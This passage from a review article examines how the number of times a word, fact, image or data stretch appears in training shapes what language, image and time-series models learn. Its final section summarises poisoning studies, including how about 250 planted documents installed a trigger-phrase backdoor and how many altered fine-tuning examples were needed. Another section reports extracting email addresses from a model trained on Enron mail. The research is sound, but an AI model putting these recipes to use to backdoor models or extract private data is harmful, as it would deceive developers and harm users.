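The error rate also depends on how often the verb's other form occurs. When BERT was trained on unaltered text, its error rate on nonsense sentences was 2.2% if the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the other form. If the other form was at least 16 times as frequent, the error rate was 62.5%, which is worse than guessing. In an extreme case, BERT got "longs" (as in "she longs for home") wrong 98.5% of the time, and "long" occurs 490 times as often as "longs".

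Those figures are correlations, and a verb form that is rare compared with the verb's other form also tends to be rare overall. Wei and colleagues therefore controlled the counts, holding one form of each verb at 100 occurrences, and in a second series at 1,000, while varying the other from 1 to 10,000. BERT made more errors on the form with the fixed count as the other form became more frequent. Extra training examples can therefore make a model worse at a rare word if they contain a competing form.

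The verb probe did not get worse as the competing form became more frequent. BERT still represented the grammatical number of the rarer form but tended to produce the more common one anyway, much as the Waterbirds network represented the bird but answered according to the background. By a rough calculation, a model that starts from each form's overall frequency would need more than 2.8 in log-odds of evidence from the subject to favor the rarer form when the other is 16 times as frequent, and more than 6.2 when it is 490 times as frequent.

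### Nouns

How often a noun occurs in training seems to make no difference to how well a model handles its grammatical agreement. *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) tested three models on ten kinds of sentence in which a verb or a word like "himself" has to agree with a noun. Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance between nouns, and nouns that occurred about a hundred times did as well as nouns that occurred a million times. Wei and colleagues also found no advantage for frequent nouns in their BERT.

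The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues only used nouns with at least 100 occurrences, and Yu and colleagues' comparison also starts at around that number. By then, the error on verbs had already fallen most of the way. The tasks also differ, because the model reads the noun as part of the text but has to choose the verb over a competitor. Choosing a form may take more examples than reading one, which would explain why the error on verbs kept falling after 100 occurrences.

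Yu and colleagues tested lower counts by inventing two nouns, the singular "wug" and the plural "wuz". They trained pretrained models further on five sentences containing one of the new words, repeating the sentences four times for BERT and twice for GPT-2. After sentences like "The wug is tall" or "The wug hurt himself", the models handled the new noun about as well as ordinary nouns. Sentences like "The wug walks" worked less well.

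Five sentences are far fewer than the dozens needed for the verbs, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. For a few steps, the model trained only on sentences containing the invented noun, whereas the 60 verbs were scattered through billions of words. A trained model also already represents singular and plural, so it only has to associate a new word with one of them.

Different models consistently handled some common nouns badly across tasks, which is puzzling if five sentences are enough to learn a noun. Yu and colleagues considered whether the models had forgotten what they learned, but rejected this explanation. Forgetting should hurt rare nouns most, because they have longer gaps between occurrences in training.

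### Learning a rare construction from common ones

A construction can be rare even when all its words are common. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied how small language models learn this pattern from a collection of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person hears while growing up. The pattern occurs 2,448 times, in 0.02% of the utterances.

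A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, which had the wrong word order or lacked the article, the adjective or the number. None of the test phrases occurred in training. The models passed about 70% of the items. Misra and Mahowald then deleted all 2,448 cases of the construction from the training data and trained new models, which still passed 47%.

The paper puts chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would pass 20% of the time. The result is well above 20% too. Misra and Mahowald also considered whether their search had missed some cases of the pattern. They added 300 examples of an ungrammatical word order to imitate missed cases, and the results barely changed.

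Another test replaced every phrase like "a whopping ninety pages" with a scrambled version, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text saw thousands of examples of the scrambled order, which is unlike anything else in English, but passed only 37% of the items testing it. Models that saw no examples of the original order did better on that order, which has many related patterns in English.

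Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions to find out which ones mattered. Removing phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go" made unseen cases of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. There were 62,744 of these phrases and sentences, about 26 for every case of the construction itself. Thinning out the data so that adjectives and numbers were equally common after "a" or "an" also hurt the models' performance. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect. Neither did losing text in itself, since the models did better after losing a large random selection of sentences. All these effects were smaller when the 2,448 direct examples stayed in the training text.

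Misra and Mahowald also split the cases into two halves of 1,224, one with more varied words in the construction's open slots. Models generally learned more from the more varied half, except when only the numbers were more varied.

So the count of a narrowly defined feature can badly understate how much evidence a model has about it. Even so, models may not learn new words from fewer occurrences as their knowledge of the language grows. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) trained 576 language models on text collections of different sizes and, according to its title, found no accelerating returns in their word learning.

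### Counting facts

Facts are harder to count than words because a text can state the same fact in many ways. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the capital of Peru, these would be the documents that mention both Peru and Lima. Accuracy rose with the number of such documents across several sets of questions and for models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence. It estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

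Counts like these can be too high or too low. A document may mention Peru and Lima without stating that one is the capital of the other, and *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that counting such documents makes models appear to learn more slowly than they do. Searching for an exact sentence can undercount instead. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that such a search misses copies that differ only by a curly quotation mark or a line break.

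Researchers can know exactly how often a model has seen a fact if they invent the fact and insert it into the training data themselves. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* used this method with models of 360 million parameters, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* mixed invented biographies into web text in some experiments, where most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

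These experiments used different models, texts and tests, so the gap between their figures is not surprising. Both suggest that a small model needs dozens to hundreds of exposures to learn a fact reliably from ordinary text. The wording of those exposures also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models could use a fact more flexibly after varied examples than after one repeated statement. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found that models learned invented facts better from varied documents than from terse lists.

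### Facts learned and forgotten during training

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier counts of how often real facts appear in training text. They labelled the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained 12 models on the text without the labels. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' accuracy better than the popularity of either one.

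They then tested a billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps during training. It learned 8% of the facts that occurred one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred more than 1,000 times, so frequency alone does not determine what a model can recall.

Both figures are less surprising in context. The counts cover only the 20,000 steps between two tests, less than a fifth of a pass through the data, so a fact with one to ten occurrences in that period may have had others earlier. The model can also guess some answers correctly, such as by naming a common religion. It had learned many more of the frequent facts, so it had more of them to forget. Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency. Some of the forgetting may be a small shift between two likely answers, because only the model's final answer counts.

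*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted invented facts into training data and tracked the probability the model gave them. Each exposure raised a fact's probability a little, and the gain faded unless the fact came up again. If so, a model that can only just recall a fact could easily get it right on one test and wrong on the next.

Repetition also affects how easily a false statement in the prompt overrides a fact the model can already recall, which a curve of correct answers would not show. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked it to complete the same sentence. It repeated the false answer more often when the subject and the true answer had appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps than in 100 or more.

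Larger models in the same series did better on facts with at least 100 shared passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. All of the models trained on the same text, so the comparison isolates the effect of size, although the largest had only a billion parameters.

### Teaching new facts to a trained model

Developers often update a finished model by training it further on new documents, a method called continual pre-training. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested whether this method works better for familiar subjects. They chose 100 people and places, half of them frequent in an earlier Wikipedia collection and half less frequent, and trained three models on newer versions of about 9,000 pages. Even the less frequent subjects had to appear in at least 1,000 documents.

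After each pass, the researchers asked ten questions about every subject and scored how many words of the correct answers the model produced. They counted a subject as learned if the average score reached 60%. By this standard, the models learned some of the frequent subjects, though they often forgot them later, and learned few of the less frequent ones.

The average scores give a different picture. This table shows them before the extra training and at each model's best point during it.

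| Model | Frequent subjects | Less frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% → 56% | 33% → 42% |
| LLaMA 8B | 60% → 63% | 44% → 47% |
| LLaMA 1B | 38% → 50% | 22% → 33% |

Scores on the less frequent subjects improved by about as much as scores on the frequent ones, but they started lower, so the same gain rarely brought them past the 60% threshold. That threshold was also hard to reach. Even when given the right page, LLaMA 1B averaged only 58% on the less frequent subjects. The experiment is good evidence that models begin with less knowledge of less frequent subjects, but weak evidence that they learn new facts about them more slowly.

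More passes did not help when Mousavi and colleagues trained LLaMA 1B on just the 100 main pages for 100 passes. Its score peaked at 37–38% after three to five passes, then fell to 20–23%, although its loss on the pages dropped and stayed low. The final score was below the starting score, which the figures in the table imply was about 30%.

The training probably damaged the model's general ability to answer questions, not just its memory of the facts, because its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes. The model had originally been trained to follow instructions, but the new training used plain documents. The experiment was a single run with one small model and one training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights. The result shows that repeating the same pages can do harm, but it doesn't establish three to five passes as a general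 optimum.

### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated system checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. The quality score, between 0 and 1, is the product of these two scores.

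For 16 models with known sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the coefficients to work, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database. The formula gives these values:

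| Parameters | 32 works | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

According to the formula, doubling a model's size makes up for a tenfold drop in the number of works. Extra size helps least when quality is close to 0 or 1, which may be why Gottesman and colleagues' small models gained so little on rare facts.

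The fit explains 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds another 18 percentage points. Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with a theory about overlapping representations. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so each one picks up interference from the others. If the typical interference is $1/\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ dimensions and a concept of frequency $f$ has strength $f^{\,b}$, the model recalls the concept only if

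$$f^{\,b} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad\text{so the cutoff frequency is}\qquad f^{*} = N^{-1/(2b)}$$

With $b = 1$, a model with four times as many dimensions could recall concepts that appear half as often. The theory fits the data, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations would too.

The main weakness of $S$ is that a topic with more published works contains more separate facts, but not necessarily more repetitions of each one. A model can also give any ten references, and a large topic has more famous papers to draw from. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data and did not vary any counts, so a developer cannot use the formula to work out how many times to repeat a fact.

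Extrapolating from the formula is also risky. The paper estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the largest model used to fit the formula.

### When one text affects unrelated answers

A few presentations of a text can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts with an unexpected word near the end. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by suggesting it could be vermilion.

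The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, generate 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, and they ran a separate experiment for each text. They inserted the text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colours. Their measure of the spillover, which they call priming, is

$$\text{priming} = \text{mean over prompts of } \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword})}$$

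The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, training on the text usually caused priming, and when it was higher, training caused very little. The pattern held for the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The 110 texts for each keyword shared the same prompts and starting probabilities, so the pattern does not come from dividing by small numbers.

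Three presentations were enough for the relationship to appear, even when they were 20 batches apart. That is far fewer than the dozens a model needs to recall an invented fact, but the conditions favoured a quick effect. The text made up an eighth of each batch it appeared in, compared with a tiny fraction in ordinary pretraining. Raising a word's probability in related contexts is also easier than learning to answer a question correctly.

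One possible explanation is that learning an improbable word requires a larger change to the model. Raising a word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.9 means increasing its log-odds by 13.7, compared with 4.4 when starting from 0.1. Priming increased along with the model's memory of the text in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear.

They did show that the improbable word is at least part of the cause. They added intermediate explanations to the 48 texts with the strongest priming, making the keyword less surprising while keeping the content. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memory of the text largely intact.

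## Does sensitivity level off after a threshold number of repetitions?

Many of the response curves described so far are low at small counts, rise, and then flatten. In one experiment, for instance, recall of invented facts levelled off at around 1,000 exposures. These curves suggest that a model generally becomes sensitive to a feature after a threshold number of repetitions, and that further repetitions then add little.

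The rule combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that repetition has almost no effect below a certain count, called the lower threshold. The second is that sensitivity reaches a plateau, so more repetition adds almost nothing above a certain count. No paper seems to be the original source of the rule. It generalises from separate curves that researchers obtained with different features, models and scores, and they use "threshold" for both the start and the end of the rise.

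### A smooth curve that looks like a threshold

A gradual law can produce both a threshold and a plateau on a graph. In the one-weight model, suppose that $k$ examples contain the feature and that the correct weight is 1. Training minimises the total loss plus a penalty on the size of the weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}k(w-1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$$

The first term pulls $w$ towards 1, and the pull gets stronger with every occurrence. The second term is weight decay, which pulls $w$ towards 0 with a fixed strength $\lambda$. At the minimum, the derivative $k(w-1)+\lambda w$ is zero, so

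$$w=\frac{k}{k+\lambda}$$

The model learns this fraction of the true effect. Here $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient when the loss is summed over all examples. Most training programs average the loss over $n$ examples instead, so $\lambda$ is $n$ times the coefficient they use. The table uses $\lambda = 10$.

| Occurrences | Share of the true effect learned | Gain from one more occurrence (points) | Gain from doubling the count (points) |
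|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 23% | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.4 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 75% | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.001 | 0.5 |

One more occurrence helps most at the very start, so this model has no lower threshold. But doubling the count helps most at around 10 occurrences and less on either side. Researchers usually plot counts on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same width, and there the curve has a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. It is in fact a logistic curve:

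$$\frac{k}{k+\lambda}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln k-\ln\lambda)}}$$

The midpoint is at $k=\lambda$. Nothing special happens in the model at that count, although someone reading the graph might call it the threshold. Yang and colleagues' regression formula for planted patterns has the same form.

The width of the rise helps distinguish a gradual law from a real threshold. The penalty curve takes 81 times as many occurrences to reach 90% as to reach 10%. The earlier curve for training without a penalty, $1-(1-r)^{kE}$, takes about 22 times as many. A sharp threshold might take only two or three times as many.

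### When only a perfect answer counts

Recovery of email addresses shows a clearer lower threshold than most of the other data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to extract addresses from language models trained on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. The attempts recovered three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once, and 1,191, or about one in four, of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The rate barely changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. The paper reports no plateau, but it gives a single figure for all addresses with 50 or more occurrences, so a plateau at higher counts would not be visible.

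An address counts as recovered only if all of it is right, and that rule can create a threshold by itself. Suppose an address has five tokens, and the probability of getting each one right follows the penalty curve with $\lambda=10$. The probability of getting all five right is then 0.0006% after one occurrence, 3% after ten, 24% after 30 and 59% after 90. The recovery rate stays close to zero at first and then rises quickly, even though the model learns each token gradually.

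The researchers did not choose how many times each address appeared. An address often recurs because it is in a signature copied into every reply, so the text around frequent addresses may also be more uniform than the text around rare ones, which could make frequent addresses easier to extract.

### Recalling references

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports thresholds at both ends of the curve. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. For the real papers, Niimi scored how similar the generated reference was to the correct one, with a maximum of 1, and compared the score with the paper's citation count on Google Scholar.

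Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Niimi concludes that the model starts to memorise references at about 90 citations and reproduces them almost word for word at 1,248 or more.

The figure of 90 is the midpoint of a logistic curve. Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, and fitted them to the citation count $c$:

$$\text{rescaled similarity}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.523\,\ln c\,-\,2.360)}}$$

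This curve has the same form as the penalty curve but about half the slope. It gives 24% at 10 citations, 51% at 100, 78% at 1,000 and 92% at 10,000. The midpoint is at 90 citations, but it isn't a threshold, because going from 10% to 90% takes about 4,500 times as many citations.

The figure of 1,248 is the citation count of the least-cited paper among the references that Niimi judged to be nearly perfect. It does not come from the fitted curve, which is only at 80% at that count. Niimi also lists faulty references to papers with far more citations (3,143, 12,218 and 19,612), with similarities of 0.86, 0.82 and 0.91. In the last case, the model seems to have blended papers with nearly identical titles, two of them by the same lead author. More repetition may not prevent this kind of error if the competing paper appears just as often.

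Similarity may flatten at the top only because it cannot exceed 1. Niimi also takes the smaller scatter among highly cited papers as a sign of a threshold, but this limit would reduce the scatter too.

The model did not learn all the features of a reference at the same rate. Its accuracy on titles and first authors began to improve at fairly low citation counts, but it almost always got co-authors and journals wrong below about 1,000 citations. Its accuracy on the year did not depend on citation count. An average of curves with different midpoints rises more gradually than each curve does, so the gentle slope of the average does not rule out a sharp threshold for any single feature.

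Citation counts are also only a rough guide to how often a reference appeared in the training data. Niimi collected them in October 2025, 16 months after the model's knowledge cutoff, so they include citations from papers it could not have trained on. The 17 invented references have no citation count, so they are missing from the curve. If they mostly replaced obscure papers, recall at low citation counts was worse than the curve shows.

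### Imitating faces and painting styles

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many training images of a person or an artist's work a text-to-image model needs before its imitations become recognisable. They call this number the imitation threshold.

Training a new model for every image count would have cost too much, so the researchers compared people and artists who already appeared different numbers of times in the data. They collected four sets of 400 names and searched the training captions for each name. They then used a recognition model to discard the images that did not show the person or the style, about 40% of the total. For each name, they generated 1,000 pictures and measured their similarity to the closest training images. They sorted the names by image count and ran a change-detection algorithm to find where the average similarity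 jumps. The image count at the first jump is the imitation threshold.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The highest threshold is three times the lowest, and the threshold varies with both the model and the subject. Change detection also assumes that a sequence consists of flat stretches separated by steps, so it would find a step even in a smooth curve. If image counts were spread evenly around $\lambda$ on a logarithmic axis, it would put the step in the penalty curve at about $k=\lambda$.

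An earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), lists every change in similarity that the algorithm found. In nine of twelve cases, it found a second change at a higher image count. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the changes were at 364 and 8,571 images. The imitation threshold is therefore evidence of where similarity starts to rise, but in most cases similarity was still changing well above that threshold.

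The thresholds are less precise than their reported standard errors suggest. Verma and colleagues repeated the estimate on 1,000 random subsets of the names and give standard errors of one to five images, but these are for the average over all the subsets. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, a table in the paper gives 399 ± 3 images, while a graph gives 399 ± 85. The 85 is consistent with the spread between individual subsets, since dividing it by the square root of 1,000 gives 2.7, close to the table's 3. The threshold also depends on the analysis. For classical artists in the same model, it was 112 images in the 2024 version of the paper and 304 in the 2025 version.

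Counting the images was also difficult. The actor Thandiwe Newton appeared to have 172 images, fewer than the threshold, but the model produced a much better likeness of her than of people with similar counts, because another 12,177 images used the spelling "Thandie". Cacee Cobb had 706 images, but only six showed her alone, and the model produced a poor likeness. Politicians had about twice as many single-person images as celebrities, which Verma and colleagues suggest is why the threshold is lower for politicians.

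Searching by caption may miss most pictures of famous people. As a check, the researchers looked for ten celebrities in 100,000 random training images and found 120 matching faces, but only six of the captions contained the person's name. They consider the problem small because the missed images are a tiny share of the whole dataset. However, the missed images are a large share of the images of each person, unless many of the matches were false. Missing them may still have little effect on the thresholds, since the model probably learns little about what a name refers to from a picture whose caption omits it.

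Two checks support the estimates. Fifteen people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of likeness agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. More importantly, Verma and colleagues trained models on new people or styles, using image counts they chose above and below the estimated thresholds, and the results differed from the estimates by at most 10%. This is good evidence that the estimates roughly locate the start of the rise for those models. It does not show that the threshold is a safe limit for any particular person, although they propose using it as a basis for copyright and privacy claims.

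### Planted rainfall records

Time-series models forecast future values from past ones. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) controlled how many times a stretch of data, which is the feature here, appeared in training. They took 8,000 576-day stretches of daily rainfall data and added 180 more in 1 to 32 versions each, some as exact copies and others as altered ones. They then trained existing models on this collection for ten passes, so the models processed the exact copies between 10 and 320 times.

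Training improved forecasts for all the rainfall data, so the researchers compared the planted stretches with 400 stretches left out of training. A planted stretch counted as standing out if its loss fell more than the loss on 95% of those 400. The table shows the results for exact copies in Chronos 46M, a model with 46 million parameters. The last column shows how much more the loss fell, on average, for planted stretches than for unplanted ones, in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

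| Exposures | Planted stretches that stood out | Extra fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 40% | 21.8 |
| 40 | 60% | 17.7 |
| 80 | 80% | 32.1 |
| 160 | 90% | 78.5 |
| 320 | 100% | 155.9 |

The middle column has reached its maximum of 100%, so its apparent threshold and plateau may not mean that sensitivity levels off. In the last column, the fall in loss shows no plateau and roughly doubles between 160 and 320 exposures. Each row covers only ten stretches, which may be why the average dips at 40.

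The fall in loss is also limited because cross-entropy cannot go below zero. This model's usual loss on similar data is about 130 nats, so the extra fall could double again, to more than 300 nats, only if the planted stretches started with well over twice the usual loss. The curve must therefore flatten soon after 320 exposures, because the model will have almost nothing left to learn about those stretches.

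The lower threshold in this study is the number of exposures at which an effect becomes statistically detectable in ten stretches. The researchers tested how many stretches stood out and how much the loss fell on average. Some of the thresholds below are given as ranges because the two tests gave different results.

| Model | Exposures before exact copies were detectable |
|---|---|
| Chronos 709M | 8–20 |
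| TimesFM 200M | 9–10 |
| Chronos 46M | 20–40 |
| Lag-Llama | 80–320 |
| Moirai small | not detected at up to 320 |

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati chose a learning rate for each model that kept its training stable, and the rate for TimesFM and Moirai was a tenth of the rate for the others. Raising Moirai's rate to match did not help. The two Chronos models used the same rate, and after 20 exposures 80% of the planted stretches stood out in the larger one, compared with 40% in the smaller.

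A more sensitive measure can lower the threshold. Chronos 46M passed neither test after ten exposures. But when the researchers briefly trained it further on groups of ten stretches, its weights changed less for stretches it had already processed ten times than for unplanted ones. The difference was several times the variation between repeated runs, so the model had probably learned something about the planted stretches before it could pass either test.

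Sensitivity also depends on the type of repetition. Near-copies with a 0.99 correlation to the original did not make the original detectable in either Chronos model at any dose, while TimesFM responded from 40 exposures. Copies within one pass may also have more effect than repeated passes. In Chronos 709M, eight copies in a single pass were detectable, but one copy over ten passes was not. That comparison is only suggestive because it used different stretches at different stages of training.

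These thresholds are probably lower than in ordinary pretraining, because the planted versions made up 19% of the training set and the models trained on them last, with no later data to weaken what they had learned.

### The flat stretch before learning starts

"Plateau" can also refer to the flat stretches of loss, mentioned earlier, that end in a sudden drop. Those plateaus appear when loss is plotted against training time, and they come before learning instead of after it. Repetition can shorten them.

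*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies this in transformers. Attention is the part of a transformer that computes a weighted average of its input tokens, and it is sparse when nearly all of the weight is on a few of them. In the paper's simplest task, the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ numbers each, and the correct output depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn both to attend to that vector and to convert it into the output.

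At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector has a weight of only $1/T$ and the conversion improves slowly. Until the conversion has improved a little, shifting attention does not reduce the error, so attention gets no useful gradient. Each part then speeds up the other, and the loss drops quickly. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is roughly

$$t\approx\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\big)$$

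If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in each sequence, the flat stretch is about $B$ times shorter. Repetition across sequences also helps. If the same special vector takes the relevant position in a fraction $p$ of the sequences, the length of the flat stretch is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With $d=64$, using the special vector in half of the sequences cuts the flat stretch to a quarter of its length, and using it in 10% of them shortens it by 17%. Using it in 1% makes almost no difference. The benefit extends to the other vectors because learning the special one directs attention to the right position. In the long run, however, this kind of repetition slows learning.

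Ordinary small transformers trained to look up one item in a list of pairs showed the same pattern. They learned up to four times as fast with repetition within a sequence and up to twice as fast with repetition across sequences, even when tested on sequences without repetition. With too much repetition, they learned shortcuts that failed on those tests, such as giving the most frequent answer.

*Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) found a similar benefit in arithmetic. Repeating a random set of 50,000 examples 3,000 times each during a training run of 600 million exposures raised a model's score on greatest common divisors from 37 to 69. Choosing the repeated examples more carefully did not improve the score further.

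If a model learns a feature abruptly after a period of no progress, its response curve can have a sharp lower threshold that depends on when training stops. Suppose a feature with $k$ occurrences stays unlearned for $1{,}000/k$ passes and is then learned abruptly. After 20 passes, the model will have learned the features that occur more than 50 times and almost nothing about the others. After 100 passes, the cutoff will be 10 occurrences. Waiting times in the model of Shen and colleagues depend on frequency in this way.

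### How much of the rule holds up?

A lower threshold reasonably describes some features in some training runs, but the number found in one case does not carry over to others. Networks responded to a strong noise pattern after one to three images, the recovery of email addresses rose sharply after 13 occurrences, and the imitation thresholds are in the hundreds. Even for exact copies of the same kind of data, time-series models needed from 8 to more than 320 exposures. Part of this variation comes from the scores and statistical tests, which can miss a weak response.

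The evidence for a plateau is weaker. Learning has to level off eventually, because a weight reaches its target or the loss approaches zero. But the clearest plateaus in these studies occur where the score has little or no room left to rise. Elsewhere, the response often kept growing. BERT's errors on rare verbs, for example, were still falling between 3,000 and 10,000 occurrences. More exposures can also reduce performance, as when LLaMA 1B's recall fell after the first few passes over the same pages.

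Even after a model reaches perfect accuracy, a feature's frequency can still affect how strongly the model represents it. Lampinen and colleagues trained a model on data in which one feature was present in only 10% of examples and another of equal difficulty was more common. The model was perfectly accurate on both, but the rarer feature accounted for less of the variation in the model's last internal layer.

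## Does the number of occurrences matter, or their share of the data?

Suppose 100 documents state a fact, and a developer makes the training set ten times larger without adding anything about it. The count is still 100, but the share is a tenth of what it was. If the count determines what the model learns, 100 documents are still enough, but if the share does, the fact now needs 1,000. A large dataset can therefore dilute the effect of a few private records or malicious texts only if the share matters. Shen and colleagues' theory puts the cutoff for learning at a fixed count, but experiments on language models support both answers.

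### Evidence for the count

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted backdoors, hidden rules that make a model behave differently whenever a trigger phrase appears. In the main experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

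The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 altered documents scattered at random through the training text. The usual amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly optimal for a fixed amount of compute. To vary the amount of data while keeping model size fixed, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

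In every model, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, and 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. If success depended on the share of the data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the 600-million-parameter model. Share could still have a weak effect, because the required number could have doubled between two models, within the range of 100 to 250, without changing which runs succeeded.

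Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the share of altered examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor worked about equally well after the same number of altered examples, however much clean text came between them. But when they put more altered examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on altered examples. This would make sense with Adam, which limits how far a single step can move the weights.

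The amount of earlier clean training made no difference either. With the same learning rate, four batches of altered text were enough whether training started from the checkpoint at 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, gave the same picture. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 altered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the success rate with $k$ altered examples in a dataset of $n$:

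$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 altered examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. Such fits are useful only for the trend, because the corresponding formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 examples, well below the measured numbers.

The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. When it was raised 16-fold, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 examples instead of 90. Altered examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning and mostly failed when they all came at the beginning.

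### Evidence for the share

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hubble*. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They planted each book passage, invented biography and test question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the count chosen at random. They removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts so the counts would be accurate.

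When a biography appeared the same number of times in both collections, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger one on nearly all the tests. With the smaller collection, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the model to identify a missing detail almost every time, given the rest of the biography.

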